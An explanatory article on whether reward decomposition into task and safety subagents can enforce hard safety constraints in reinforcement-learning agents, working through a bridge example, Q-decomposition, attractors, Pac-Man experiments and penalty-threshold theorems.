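# Whether reward decomposition can enforce hard safety constraints in learned agents

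## What are task and safety subagents, and what is a hard constraint?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward, a number the designer assigns to outcomes. A delivery robot might get 10 points for each parcel that arrives and lose points for each collision. Usually one number per step combines everything the designer cares about. Reward decomposition splits that number into parts (say, one for deliveries and one for collisions), and the agent learns to forecast each part separately. The components that make these forecasts are called subagents. Another component, the arbiter, adds the forecasts for each action and picks the action with the largest total.

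A designer may have one subagent predict only safety violations, hoping it will stop the agent whenever the task subagents favour a dangerous action. Whether the design can guarantee this depends partly on arithmetic and partly on the meanings of "guarantee" and "safety constraint", which the literature uses in several ways.

### Policies, values and the bridge

The standard model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy assigns each state either an action or a probability for each action.

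Later rewards count for less. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 is worth 10 on the present step, 9 on the next and 8.1 on the one after that. The action value, or Q-value, of taking action a in state s is the expected discounted total if the agent takes a now and follows a stated policy π afterwards. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, write it as

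$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,\pi,\ s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big].$$

An action's value depends on the policy π followed afterward, since the same action can have a higher value when good choices follow it than when bad ones do. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected discounted total reward.

Suppose an agent at a junction, J, has to get to the far side of a ravine. It can take a long detour or cross a bridge, B. The discount factor is 0.9. An episode (one run from start to finish) ends when the agent reaches the far side or falls.

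| State | Action | What happens | Task value |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | Take the detour | No risk; reward 10 on the third step | 8.1 |
| J | Step onto the bridge | The agent is at B, with no reward yet | 8.55, if it then crosses |
| B | Cross | Reward 10 with probability 0.95; a fall with probability 0.05 | 9.5 |
| B | Go back | The agent is at J again, with no reward | Depends on what it then does at J |

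The detour earns the reward of 10 on the third step, so after two steps of discounting its value is 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. Crossing from B earns the reward immediately, but only 95% of the time, so its value is 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. Starting from J adds one step, which reduces the value of crossing to 0.9 × 9.5 = 8.55. An agent with only the task reward therefore steps onto the bridge and crosses, because this is worth 0.45 more than the detour.

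The task value partly reflects the danger, since the chance of a fall lowers it from 10 to 9.5. But it treats a fall only as missing out on 10 points. Any further harm from falling has to be represented by a separate penalty, a reward of −p for each fall.

### Splitting the reward

Suppose the reward is a sum of m parts, R = R₁ + … + Rₘ. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so the action values add up in the same way:

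$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}Q_i^{\pi}(s,a).$$

The equation has the same π on both sides and holds when every component predicts its own reward under that policy. MacGlashan and colleagues prove a version with a weight on each component, which lets a designer change the weights without changing what each component has to predict.

People have used this decomposition for several purposes, most of them unrelated to safety. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, by Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, uses it to explain an agent's choices. When a car in a racing game swerves, a single Q-value doesn't show whether it swerved to get closer to the goal or to avoid a crash, but a separate Q-value for each type of reward does. The paper's experiments include Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing in which a safe landing earns 100 points, a crash loses 100, and burning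 fuel also loses points. The crash penalty is added to the fuel penalty, so a crash counts the same as burning a certain amount of fuel.

The word "subagent" can suggest more independence than the software has. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) trains a separate learning agent on each part of the reward, but the agents' networks can share layers, and one can equally view the whole system as a single agent with several output heads. The design with a central arbiter goes back to Russell and Zimdars's *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2003).

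The agent in the bridge example has two subagents. The task subagent receives 10 when the agent reaches the far side. The safety subagent receives −p for a fall and 0 for everything else. The safety subagent values the detour no more than walking back and forth between J and B forever, because neither risks a fall and both score zero. The design therefore has to use the task values to choose among the safe options, and the difficulty is doing so without letting them outweigh the safety values.

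### Four things people call a safety constraint

The strictest requirement is zero risk. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, state it with a cost function c that is positive in unsafe states and zero elsewhere:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r(s_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_{\pi}\big[\exists t:\ c(s_t)>0\big]=0.$$

This constraint forbids crossing the bridge, and would do so even if the chance of a fall were one in a million. It allows the agent to stand at B, because the agent can still turn round. B is in the viability kernel, which *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) defines as the set of states from which the agent can still avoid failure for ever. The best policy under the constraint takes the detour and earns 8.1.

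The main sense of "hard constraint" is zero risk. Wagner and colleagues are concerned with robots that work near people, where they see no meaningful "acceptable" amount of catastrophic failure. Other writers classify constraints differently. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) mentions an earlier survey, written from a control theory and robotics perspective, that distinguishes soft, probabilistic and hard constraints.

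A risk budget, by contrast, sets a limit above zero. It is usually expressed as a constrained MDP, in which the agent maximises expected reward while keeping expected cost at or below a threshold. According to Wagner and colleagues, most work on safe reinforcement learning takes this form. They give the example of a threshold of 25 in Safety Gymnasium, a suite of simulated robot tasks. The formulation suits battery drain or wear, some of which is unavoidable whenever the agent acts.

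In the bridge example, suppose the budget allows a fall with probability 0.02. The best policy then randomises at J, taking the bridge 40 per cent of the time and the detour otherwise. The probability of a fall is 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02, and the task value is 0.4 × 8.55 + 0.6 × 8.1 = 8.28. The agent uses the whole budget because taking the bridge less often would lower the task value.

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list seven common formulations and sort them by whether the limit applies to an expectation or has to hold "almost surely", that is, with probability one. An almost-sure limit does not always mean zero risk. One formulation requires the accumulated cost of a run to stay below a threshold with probability one, but if the threshold is above zero, every run may still contain some violation. An expected-cost limit of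 exactly zero, however, does mean zero risk, because costs are never negative and an average of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them (up to events of probability zero) are zero. Wagner and colleagues rely on this when they apply standard constrained-MDP techniques to the hard problem.

Lexicographic priority needs no threshold. It orders policies as a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters agree. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) defines it as maximising one reward and then, among the policies that achieve that maximum, maximising another. If safety comes first, even the smallest gain in safety outweighs any gain in the task, as *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) points out.

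In the bridge example, lexicographic priority and a zero-risk constraint pick the same policy because a riskless route exists. If there is no way back from B and the detour has a 1 per cent risk of its own, no policy satisfies the zero-risk constraint, and the constraint alone doesn't help the agent choose. A lexicographic agent takes the detour because its risk is 1 per cent rather than 5. Skalse and colleagues count it as an advantage that the designer need not know in advance how much safety the environment permits. But a lexicographic agent can run a considerable risk without breaking any rule, so long as every alternative is riskier.

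The summing arbiter, as it stands, has none of these three. It has only a penalty, which a large enough reward can outweigh. Massiani and colleagues observe that reinforcement-learning practitioners commonly subtract a penalty for failure and treat its size as a "mere heuristic". *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark for agents that see their surroundings through a camera, includes a baseline that multiplies the safety cost by a fixed number and subtracts the result from the reward. In tests with multipliers of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2, the results ranged widely along the trade-off between reward and cost. With a well-chosen multiplier the baseline did very well, and in one environment it had nearly zero cost and the highest reward of any method that stayed within the cost limit. But finding that multiplier took long trial and error, and the method offers no way to aim at a given cost budget.

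Some of this has a mathematical cause. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, gives the example of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε for some small ε. The solution is the point where sin x = ε. If we replace the constraint with a penalty and minimise cos x + c sin x, no value of c gives this solution, because the minimum always falls at an end of the interval, either at x = π/2, which badly breaks the constraint, or at x = 0, which is more cautious than necessary.

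The bridge with a budget of 0.02 behaves in much the same way. The total value of a random choice between two routes is a weighted average of their totals, so one of the pure routes is always at least as good. The 40/60 policy is optimal only at the single p where the routes tie, and every other mixture is also optimal at that p. This is a strong objection to using penalties in place of a risk budget. It is a weaker objection to using them in place of a zero-risk constraint, because the zero-risk solution on the bridge is a pure route, the detour, and a penalty might well produce it.

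### Three claims a guarantee can make

Even with the constraint fixed, "guaranteed safe" can refer to different things. A guarantee may apply to the optimal policy, which is the exact solution of the decision problem and involves no learning. Massiani and colleagues prove results of this type and say that learning safely is not their subject. For the bridge, such a theorem would state that, for given values of p, every policy with the highest summed value avoids crossing. It would not establish whether any actual agent ends up with one of those policies.

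Claims about the policy an agent actually learns are harder to prove. Skalse and colleagues prove that their value-based method converges to a lexicographically optimal policy, given finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards and some further conditions. One condition is that the method's tolerance for near-ties is smaller than the smallest gap between the values of any two actions, which generally can't be known beforehand. Wagner and colleagues prove that an idealised version of their algorithm converges to zero cost where zero-cost policies exist, but they prove only local improvements for the version they run on a computer.

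Convergence also describes the limit of endless training, whereas *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) has results for finite training. With S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, its algorithm needs on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes (ignoring logarithmic factors) to return a policy whose reward is within ε of the best and whose cost exceeds the limit by at most ε. To return a policy that does not exceed the limit at all, it needs on the order of SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes, where ζ measures how much room the safest policy leaves under the limit. "Zero violation" here means staying within the limit, which may be well above zero. If the limit is zero, as it is for a hard constraint, no policy can leave any room beneath it, so ζ is zero and the formula gives no finite number of episodes.

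The convergence theorem of Skalse and colleagues requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often during training. On the bridge, that includes crossing from B, so the agent will fall about once in every twenty crossings while learning a policy that never crosses. This does not contradict the theorem, which Skalse and colleagues say guarantees a safe policy in the limit, not safety while learning. Wagner and colleagues likewise assume that training takes place in a simulator or another controlled setting where violations do no harm.

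The assumption fails for a robot that has to learn in the field, so *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies constraints that must hold with probability one even during training. It names planetary exploration and healthcare as uses. In Wachi and colleagues' table, some algorithms have a safety guarantee only after convergence, some also have one during training, and several of the best known have neither. The methods with a guarantee during training typically limit the cost of every step. Constrained-MDP methods more often limit an average, as *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes, and individual policies during learning can break the limit even when the average stays within it.

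For the summing arbiter, it makes sense to start with the claim about the optimal policy, because better learning cannot fix a design that fails there. At J, the task values favour the unsafe route by 0.45 points. If the arbiter adds the two sets of values, the safety subagent can offset that difference only through the size of p. Is there any p, or any other rule for combining the values, that makes the safety subagent win every time, whatever the task rewards and however small the chance of a fall?

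## What does an agent that adds up its subagents' values actually optimise?

An arbiter that adds up its subagents' values learns the same policy as a single agent trained on one combined reward, provided the subagents learn in the right way. In the bridge example, the combined reward is the task reward minus p for every fall. If each subagent instead learns as though it were alone, the sum can favour actions that make no progress towards any subagent's goal.

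### Q-decomposition

Russell and Zimdars gave the design the name Q-decomposition. At every time step, the agent goes through the same loop:

1. Each subagent sends the arbiter its Q-value for every action available in the current state s.
2. The arbiter adds the Q-values for each action and takes the action a with the largest sum. Now and then it tries another action, so that the agent keeps exploring.
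3. The environment moves to a new state s′, and each subagent receives its own part of the reward, rᵢ.
4. The arbiter picks the next action a′ in the same way, and each subagent adjusts its estimate using a′.

The adjustment in the last step is an update rule called Sarsa, after the quantities it uses (state, action, reward, state, action). With a learning rate α between 0 and 1, it is

$$Q_i(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a)+\alpha\big[r_i+\gamma\,Q_i(s',a')\big].$$

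The action a′ is the same for every subagent, so the safety subagent learns what happens when the arbiter chooses the actions, including when it passes over a safer one. Sprague and Ballard published a design called GM-Sarsa in the same year, and *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) treats the two as equivalent.

Russell and Zimdars prefer this design to ones in which subagents only recommend actions. The bridge example shows one reason. If the task subagent recommends the bridge and the safety subagent recommends the detour, the arbiter has one vote for each and cannot tell how much the routes differ in value for either subagent. With Q-values, the arbiter can compare the bridge's 0.45 advantage for the task with the expected penalty for crossing it.

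The equation in the previous section, by which component values add up to the total value, holds for any fixed policy. The arbiter's policy changes as the subagents learn, so the proof needs another step. Suppose that learning has settled, and let a\*(s′) be the action with the largest sum in state s′. Each subagent's values then satisfy

$$Q_i(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[r_i+\gamma\,Q_i(s',a^*(s'))\big].$$

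Now add these equations over all the subagents, writing Q for the summed values and r for the summed reward:

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma\,Q(s',a^*(s'))\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big].$$

The second equality holds because a\* is defined as the action that maximises Q. The result is the Bellman optimality equation for the summed reward, whose only solution is the optimal action values. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) gives this proof for subagents ("advisors" in the paper) that all observe the full state.

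The proof shows what the values must be if they converge, but not whether they converge. The first version of *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* had already compared the subagents with a single agent that uses Q-learning, a standard algorithm that updates each value towards the reward plus γ times the highest value in the next state. If every subagent sees the full state and uses the arbiter's highest-valued action as a′, their updates add up to exactly the update the single agent would make on the total reward. The sum therefore converges whenever ordinary Q-learning would. Standard Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next, even if it is exploratory, so exploration has to decrease towards zero for the values to become optimal.

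Splitting the reward and summing the subagents' values creates no safety constraint. Suppose the penalty for falling is p = 20. The task subagent values stepping onto the bridge at 8.55, and the safety subagent values it at 0.9 × 0.05 × (−20) = −0.9, given that the arbiter would cross from B. The sum is 7.65, less than the 8.1 for the detour, so the agent takes the detour. With p = 5 the sum is 8.325 and the agent crosses. A single agent that received 10 for arriving and −p for falling would make the same choice in both cases. Calling the penalty term a safety subagent gives it no more influence than it had as a penalty. Weighting the safety values separately does not help either, because multiplying them by 3 has the same effect as tripling p. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the same point about priorities, noting that a low-priority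 subtask with large enough rewards can still determine the choice.

The split does add information. Dividing the safety value of −0.9 by −20 gives 0.045, the discounted probability of a fall if the agent steps onto the bridge. No one could recover that from the total of 7.65. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) uses the split to explain a robot's choices. Each possible action corresponds to a pixel in an image, and a separate network for each part of the reward estimates the value of every pixel. The robot picks the pixel with the highest sum, and all the networks use that joint choice in their updates, so the behaviour matches training on the total reward. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) allows quite elaborate ways of splitting a reward into channels, but requires their weighted sum to recover the original reward,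 so the goal stays the same.

### The illusion of control

Russell and Zimdars report that the overall policy is globally optimal if every subagent learns with Sarsa, but suboptimal if they all use Q-learning. They illustrate their method in two domains that require several behaviours to work together, which Laroche and colleagues list as racing and scheduling.

The difference lies in one term of the update. A subagent that runs Q-learning on its own reward updates towards

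$$r_i+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_i(s',a').$$

A subagent's values assume that it will choose every action from the next step onwards. This would be correct for an agent that chose its own actions, but the arbiter chooses the subagent's actions and may never select the ones the subagent values most. This mistaken assumption is known as the illusion of control. *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls the resulting values "selfish" estimates.

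At B, the safety subagent's values are −0.05p for crossing and 0 for going back. Q-learning uses the larger value, 0, which assumes the agent will turn back, so the safety subagent values stepping onto the bridge from J at 0.9 × 0 = 0, whatever p is. The task subagent assumes the agent will cross and values the same step at 8.55. The arbiter adds the two values and chooses the bridge because 8.55 is more than the detour's 8.1. Each subagent's value is correct under its own assumption, but the agent would have to both cross and turn back to achieve their sum.

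At B the penalty finally counts. Crossing has a summed value of 9.5 − 0.05p. Going back has a task value of 0.9 × 8.55 = 7.695, because the task subagent's best plan from J is to return to the bridge, and a safety value of 0. Crossing therefore wins as long as

$$9.5-0.05p>7.695,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p<36.1.$$

The table compares these sums with the correct ones for a moderate and a large penalty.

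| State and action | p = 20, separate Q-learning | p = 20, correct sum | p = 100, separate Q-learning | p = 100, correct sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J, take the detour | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| J, step onto the bridge | 8.55 | 7.65 | 8.55 | 6.56 |
| B, cross | 8.5 | 8.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| B, go back | 7.70 | 7.29 | 7.70 | 7.29 |

The optimal policy takes the detour for every penalty p above 10, but no value of p makes the agent with separate Q-learners do so, because p does not enter the comparison at J. With p = 20, the agent crosses the bridge and falls in one run out of twenty. With p = 100, it steps onto the bridge, turns back and repeats this forever, so it never falls but never delivers anything.

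Laroche and colleagues found the same kind of trap and called it an attractor. Their simplest example has one state, where the agent can stay or go to one of two goals, worth r₁ and r₂. Reaching either goal ends the episode. Under separate Q-learning, staying has a summed value of γr₁ + γr₂, because each subagent's value is calculated as if the agent will go to that subagent's goal on the next step. If both goals are worth 1 and γ is 0.9, staying scores 1.8 and going to either goal scores 1, so the agent stays forever and earns nothing. They compare this with Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves because it can't choose between food and water, but note that randomness would break the donkey's tie and doesn't help the agent, because staying has strictly the highest sum.

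The general cause is that separate Q-learning adds up the subagents' maxima, whereas the correct equation takes the maximum of their sum. The sum of the maxima is never smaller, and it is larger whenever no single action is best for all the subagents. A state is an attractor if γ times the sum of its separate maxima is greater than the summed value of its best action. At B the separate maxima are 9.5 and 0, and 0.9 × 9.5 = 8.55, which is more than the summed value of crossing when p is above 19, so B is an attractor for those values of p. If the agent could stand still, it would then stay at B, in the middle of the bridge. Because it cannot, it crosses until p reaches 36.1 and then begins to walk back and forth.

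A lower discount factor can remove attractors by reducing the value of goals the agent puts off. Laroche and colleagues prove that a state can't be an attractor if outcomes are certain, every action can be undone, no reward is negative, and γ is at most 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of actions. For an agent with four actions, that limit is one third. The theorem doesn't directly apply to a safety subagent, because its conditions exclude any subagent with a penalty.

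They tested the idea in Pac-Boy, a simplified version of Ms. Pac-Man. The player moves through an 11 × 11 maze with 75 places where fruit may appear and two ghosts that move at random. Each fruit is worth 1, and contact with a ghost costs 10. With separate Q-learning and γ = 0.9, Pac-Boy went to the middle of the maze and stood there until a ghost came close, and the agent barely outscored a simple linear Q-learner. With γ = 0.4, it collected the fruit almost optimally. Subagents that followed the arbiter's policy also performed nearly optimally at γ = 0.9. With noisy rewards, they outperformed the γ = 0.4 agent even when their noise had 100 times the variance.

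Separate Q-learning can still produce agents that avoid hazards well. The Pac-Boy agent that stood in the middle of the maze avoided the ghosts perfectly, and Laroche and colleagues attribute the good ghost avoidance at γ = 0.4 to the same local optimisation. The bridge agent with p = 100 also never falls. When a safety subagent's values are computed as if it will control every later action, they measure whether a violation is still avoidable, which is useful to know. But the arbiter adds them to task values computed for a quite different future. As a result, the agent takes risks it should have avoided when the penalty is moderate and gets nothing done when it is large.

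A third option is to have every subagent evaluate the same random policy. All the subagents then predict the same future, so their values add up correctly and there are no attractors, but in that future the agent acts at random. Laroche and colleagues remark that such an agent would avoid crossing a bridge, and it does so here. Under a policy that picks at random between the two available actions in both J and B, stepping onto the bridge has a task value of about 7.42, already less than the 8.1 for the detour. The agent therefore takes the detour even with p = 0, when crossing is optimal.

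### Ghosts against pellets

People accept these distortions because small problems are much easier to learn. Laroche and colleagues trained a neural network on 1,000 example positions from a fruit-collecting game, varying only the quantity it had to predict. The sum of separately optimal values was easier to learn than the true optimal value. Although the sum is the worse target in theory, an agent that chose moves using the learned values played better with it, except when γ was close to 1 and the agent got stuck in attractors.

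The best-known demonstration is *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, which deliberately relaxes optimality to speed up learning. Its Ms. Pac-Man agent has a separate value function for each pellet, fruit and ghost, and learned close to 1,800 value functions in all. The screen has roughly 10⁷⁷ possible states, but each value function handles only about a thousand. In the standard test, the agent scored 25,304 points, against 15,693 for a human player and 6,673 for the best earlier method. When play began from random points in human games, it scored 23,770, against 15,375 for a human player and 2,251 for the best earlier method. These results date from 2017, but they still matter here because of how the designers had to weight the ghosts.

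The game doesn't deduct points for losing a life, so the designers added a penalty of 1,000 for touching a ghost, compared with 10 points for a pellet and 50 for a power pellet. They described this as a fair balance between gaining points and staying alive. The agent's score rose to about 10,000 points and then fell. As the agent learned more about the ghosts, it had increasing trouble finishing levels, because once only a few pellets remained, their total value was too small to offset the unchanged ghost penalty, and the ghost values outweighed everything else in the sum.

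The designers fixed this by rescaling the combined value of the points to between 0 and 1 and cutting the ghost weight to −10. After rescaling, the last pellet on the board can count as much as a full board did at the start. The weight of a death relative to points then depends on how much food is left, so the final agent doesn't maximise the score minus any fixed penalty. That seems sensible for playing Ms. Pac-Man, but it would be worrying for a safety constraint, since the weight of a violation relative to the task would vary from state to state in ways nobody had chosen. Pac-Boy had the same difficulty. Even with subagents that followed the arbiter's policy, the agent couldn't reliably collect the last fruits, because the ghost values outweighed them from far away.

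In principle, subagents that follow the arbiter's policy should give the optimal trade-off. They failed here because the proof requires each of them to observe the full state, and they didn't. Pac-Boy has about 10²⁸ states, so to keep the problem manageable, each fruit subagent observed only Pac-Boy's position and whether its own fruit was still there. A subagent therefore can't predict what the arbiter will do next, because that depends on all the other fruits and on the ghosts. The convergence guarantee no longer holds either, although Laroche and colleagues never saw learning fail to converge in their experiments. The small state spaces that make decomposition attractive thus often invalidate the theorem. Russell and Zimdars say only that smaller state spaces are possible "in some cases".

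The Ms. Pac-Man agent also had one component that could override the rest. The designers added an "executive memory", which recorded every sequence of moves that had completed a level without a death. When the same level came up again, this component gave the recorded move a very high value to force the arbiter to choose it. The agent reached 999,990 points, the most the game can display, in fewer than 3,000 episodes. A large enough value in the sum can therefore determine the agent's action, at least when the other values are small by comparison. This method worked because the game always started the same way in that test, so replaying old moves was a sound plan. A safety subagent would need to assign very large values in the right states without having seen every situation before.

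Saving memory is still a strong motive for building modular agents. *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms* (Shtossel and Kaminka, 2026) simulates a kind of robot that may have only a few kilobytes of memory. A robot that records whether there is an obstacle in each of the 24 cells around it has to distinguish 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million, situations. With a separate learner for each cell, each learner distinguishes only two, for a total of 48. In the experiments, each robot had eight learners, one per sensor, and a fixed procedure called the council merged their recommendations into a single action. The modular robots performed on par with robots that learned from the full state. But the design splits only the state, because all the learners in a robot receive the same reward. No learner is responsible only for safety, so the results provide little evidence about whether such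 a learner could prevail over the others.

### Incomparable rewards

Adding the subagents' values only makes sense if they are all on the same scale. When one team writes all the subagents, it can make sure they are. Simpkins and Isbell point out that every application they know of was built that way and ask what happens when a programmer combines subagents from different sources.

Simpkins and Isbell's test uses a simulated rabbit that has to find food and avoid a wolf. The food subagent receives 1 for a meal and −0.1 for every other step. The wolf subagent receives −1 for meeting the wolf and 0.1 for every other step. With these rewards, GM-Sarsa learns to balance the two goals. Simpkins and Isbell then multiplied the wolf subagent's rewards by 10, as if someone else had written it using larger numbers. On its own, this subagent would behave as before, because multiplying all its rewards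 by the same positive number doesn't change its best policy. But the combined agent settled at a noticeably lower score. They explain that an additive arbiter in this position favours avoiding the wolf almost to the exclusion of finding food.

The arithmetic that makes the rabbit overcautious can also make an agent less cautious than its designer intended. Suppose the bridge robot's delivery company raises the reward for a parcel from 10 to 100 without changing the safety subagent. All the task values grow tenfold, so the detour is worth 81 and the bridge 85.5 − 0.045p. The penalty needed to make the robot take the detour rises from 10 to 100. A robot with p = 20 used to avoid the bridge but now crosses it, even though the safety subagent's forecasts are as accurate as before.

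One response is to rescale each subagent's values before adding them, so that its worst action scores 0 and its best scores 1. *Modular Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning with Decision Values* (Tajmajer, 2017) does this and gives an example where it fails. A robot vacuum cleaner is approaching a wall and can turn left, go straight or turn right. The collision-avoidance subagent gives these actions the values 0, 0.6 and 1, and the cleaning subagent gives them 1, 0.5 and 0. Either subagent alone would turn the robot away from the wall, but the sums are 1, 1.1 and 1, so the robot drives straight into it.

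The example is a little odd because a collision-avoidance subagent ought to give its lowest value to hitting the wall. If going straight scored 0 instead of 0.6, its sum would be 0.5 and the robot would turn. The illusion of control may explain the 0.6. Tajmajer's subagents use Q-learning on their own rewards, so if the wall is a step or two away, the value for going straight is calculated as if the robot will turn right immediately afterwards. The cleaning subagent's value can likewise be calculated as if the robot will turn left, and the same disagreement may recur at the next step, closer to the wall. Rescaling makes matters worse for safety because it erases the size of the penalty. The collision-avoidance subagent's values run from 0 to 1 whether the penalty for a collision is 5 points or 5 million.

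Tajmajer's remedy is to give each subagent a second output, a "decision value" that rises as the robot gets closer to a state where that subagent would receive a reward or a penalty. The arbiter uses it to weight that subagent's values in the sum. If collision avoidance has a weight of 1 and cleaning a weight of w, the sums are w for turning left, 0.6 + 0.5w for going straight, and 1 for turning right, so the robot turns right as long as w is below 0.8. Unlike a constant weight, this lets safety count for more near a wall than in the middle of a room. But nothing in the method ensures that w will be below 0.8 near a wall. The weights are learned, and dirt next to the wall would raise both of them at once.

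Simpkins and Isbell cite an argument by Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006) that no rule for combining subagents' preferences can have every property one might want. It adapts Arrow's theorem about voting, treating subagents as voters. The rule should work for any set of subagents, and if all of them prefer an action, it should choose that action. A subagent's preference between two actions shouldn't depend on which other actions are available. Multiplying one subagent's values by a constant should make no difference, and no subagent should always get its way. With three or more actions, no rule satisfies all five conditions. The summing arbiter violates the condition about multiplying values, which is why the size of the rewards matters so much. A safety override would deliberately violate the condition that no subagent always gets its way, at least wherever the safety subagent prefers one action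 to another.

Simpkins and Isbell's own method, Arbi-Q, also relaxes the last condition, but it gives control to the arbiter, which ignores the subagents' Q-values and learns from its own reward which subagent should choose the action in each state. In the rabbit world, the arbiter learned to let the wolf subagent decide when the wolf was near and the food subagent decide when it wasn't. Multiplying the wolf subagent's rewards by 10 had no effect on Arbi-Q's performance. However, the trade-off between food and safety is now in the arbiter's reward, which is 1 for finding food, 0 for meeting the wolf and 0.5 for any other step. Ignoring discounting, a meal on one step and a meeting with the wolf on another add up to 1, the same as two uneventful steps, so this arbiter would accept one death in exchange for more than one extra meal.

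## How large must the safety penalty be?

A penalty above 10 keeps the bridge agent off the bridge, as long as it starts at the junction, J. Stepping onto the bridge and crossing has a summed value of 8.55 − 0.045p there, which drops below the detour's 8.1 once p passes 10. An agent that is already on the bridge, at B, is harder to deter. Crossing from B is worth 9.5 − 0.05p, while going back and taking the detour is worth 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29, so the agent turns back only if p is above 44.2. (The lower figure of 36.1 in the previous section applied only to separate Q-learners.)

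With p = 20, an agent that starts at J never falls. But if someone sets it down at B, it crosses, and it falls one time in twenty. Being safe from the starting state is therefore a weaker requirement than being safe from every state. The weaker requirement may be enough for a robot that always starts in the same place and whose actions always have the intended effect. A robot that people move around, or that wind can push off course, needs the stronger one.

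Both thresholds come from the same ratio. If the safe action carries no risk, the unsafe action loses when

$$p>\frac{\text{task value gained by the unsafe action}}{\text{discounted probability of a violation}}.$$

The ratio is 0.45/0.045 = 10 at J and 2.21/0.05 = 44.2 at B. The risk is nearly the same in both states, but at B the far side is one step nearer and the detour one step further away, so the agent gives up more reward by being cautious. In a larger problem, nobody can work out the ratio for every state. The published theorems put an upper bound on the numerator and a lower bound on the denominator, and they differ mainly in what they assume to get the lower bound.

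### When nothing is left to chance

Massiani and colleagues prove that some finite penalty is large enough if the dynamics are deterministic (each action in each state has exactly one outcome) and failure cannot be put off indefinitely. The designer marks some states as failures, which form the failure set. Failure is unavoidable from any state outside the viability kernel, though some of these states look harmless. In the paper's simplest example, a robot drives along a shelf. Once it goes over the edge, no action can save it, even though it has not yet broken.

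Let T_f be the longest time an agent outside the kernel can delay failure. The theorem requires T_f to be finite, which is always true in a deterministic problem with finitely many states. An agent that avoided failure for more steps than there are states would have to revisit a state, and it could then repeat that loop forever, which is impossible outside the kernel.

The penalty works if leaving the kernel is always worth less than staying inside. Write V(x) for the best task value from state x that the agent can get without ever failing, and V_p(x) for the best summed value when the agent is free to fail and pays p for it. The condition is

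$$R_{\text{out}}+\gamma\sup_{x\ \text{outside}}V_p(x)\;<\;R_{\text{in}}+\gamma\inf_{x\ \text{inside}}V(x),$$

where R_out is the largest reward for a step that ends outside the kernel and R_in is the smallest reward for a step that ends inside. The left side is the most that an agent could get by stepping out, and the right side is the least it could get by staying in.

This is enough because any policy that leaves the kernel from a state where it could have stayed can be improved. A second policy can copy it up to the step on which it leaves, then follow any safe policy from that step on. Both receive the same rewards before that step. From then on, the unsafe policy receives at most the left side of the inequality and the second policy receives at least the right side, so the second policy is strictly better. Every optimal policy therefore stays in the kernel, where it never incurs the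 penalty, so the policy with the highest summed value is also the safe policy with the highest task value. Raising p further does not change which policies are optimal.

What remains is to find a p that makes the condition true. Outside the kernel, the agent collects at most some largest reward R̄ on each step. Within T_f steps it fails and pays p, and discounting shrinks that payment to no less than γ^{T_f} p. This gives

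$$V_p(x)\le \bar R\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma}-\gamma^{T_f}p .$$

Substituting this bound into the condition and solving for p gives the threshold:

$$p^{*}=\frac{1}{\gamma^{T_f}}\left[\bar R\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma}+\frac{R_{\text{out}}-R_{\text{in}}}{\gamma}-\inf_{x\ \text{inside}}V(x)\right].$$

The bracketed term bounds what the agent could gain by leaving the kernel. The factor γ^{T_f} replaces the probability of a violation because failure is certain here, and only the delay before it reduces the penalty's effect. The table gives the threshold for rewards between 0 and 1 when the worst state in the kernel has value 0.

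| Longest time to failure, T_f | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 23 | 13 |
| 50 | 2,147 | 68 |
| 100 | about 418,000 | 177 |

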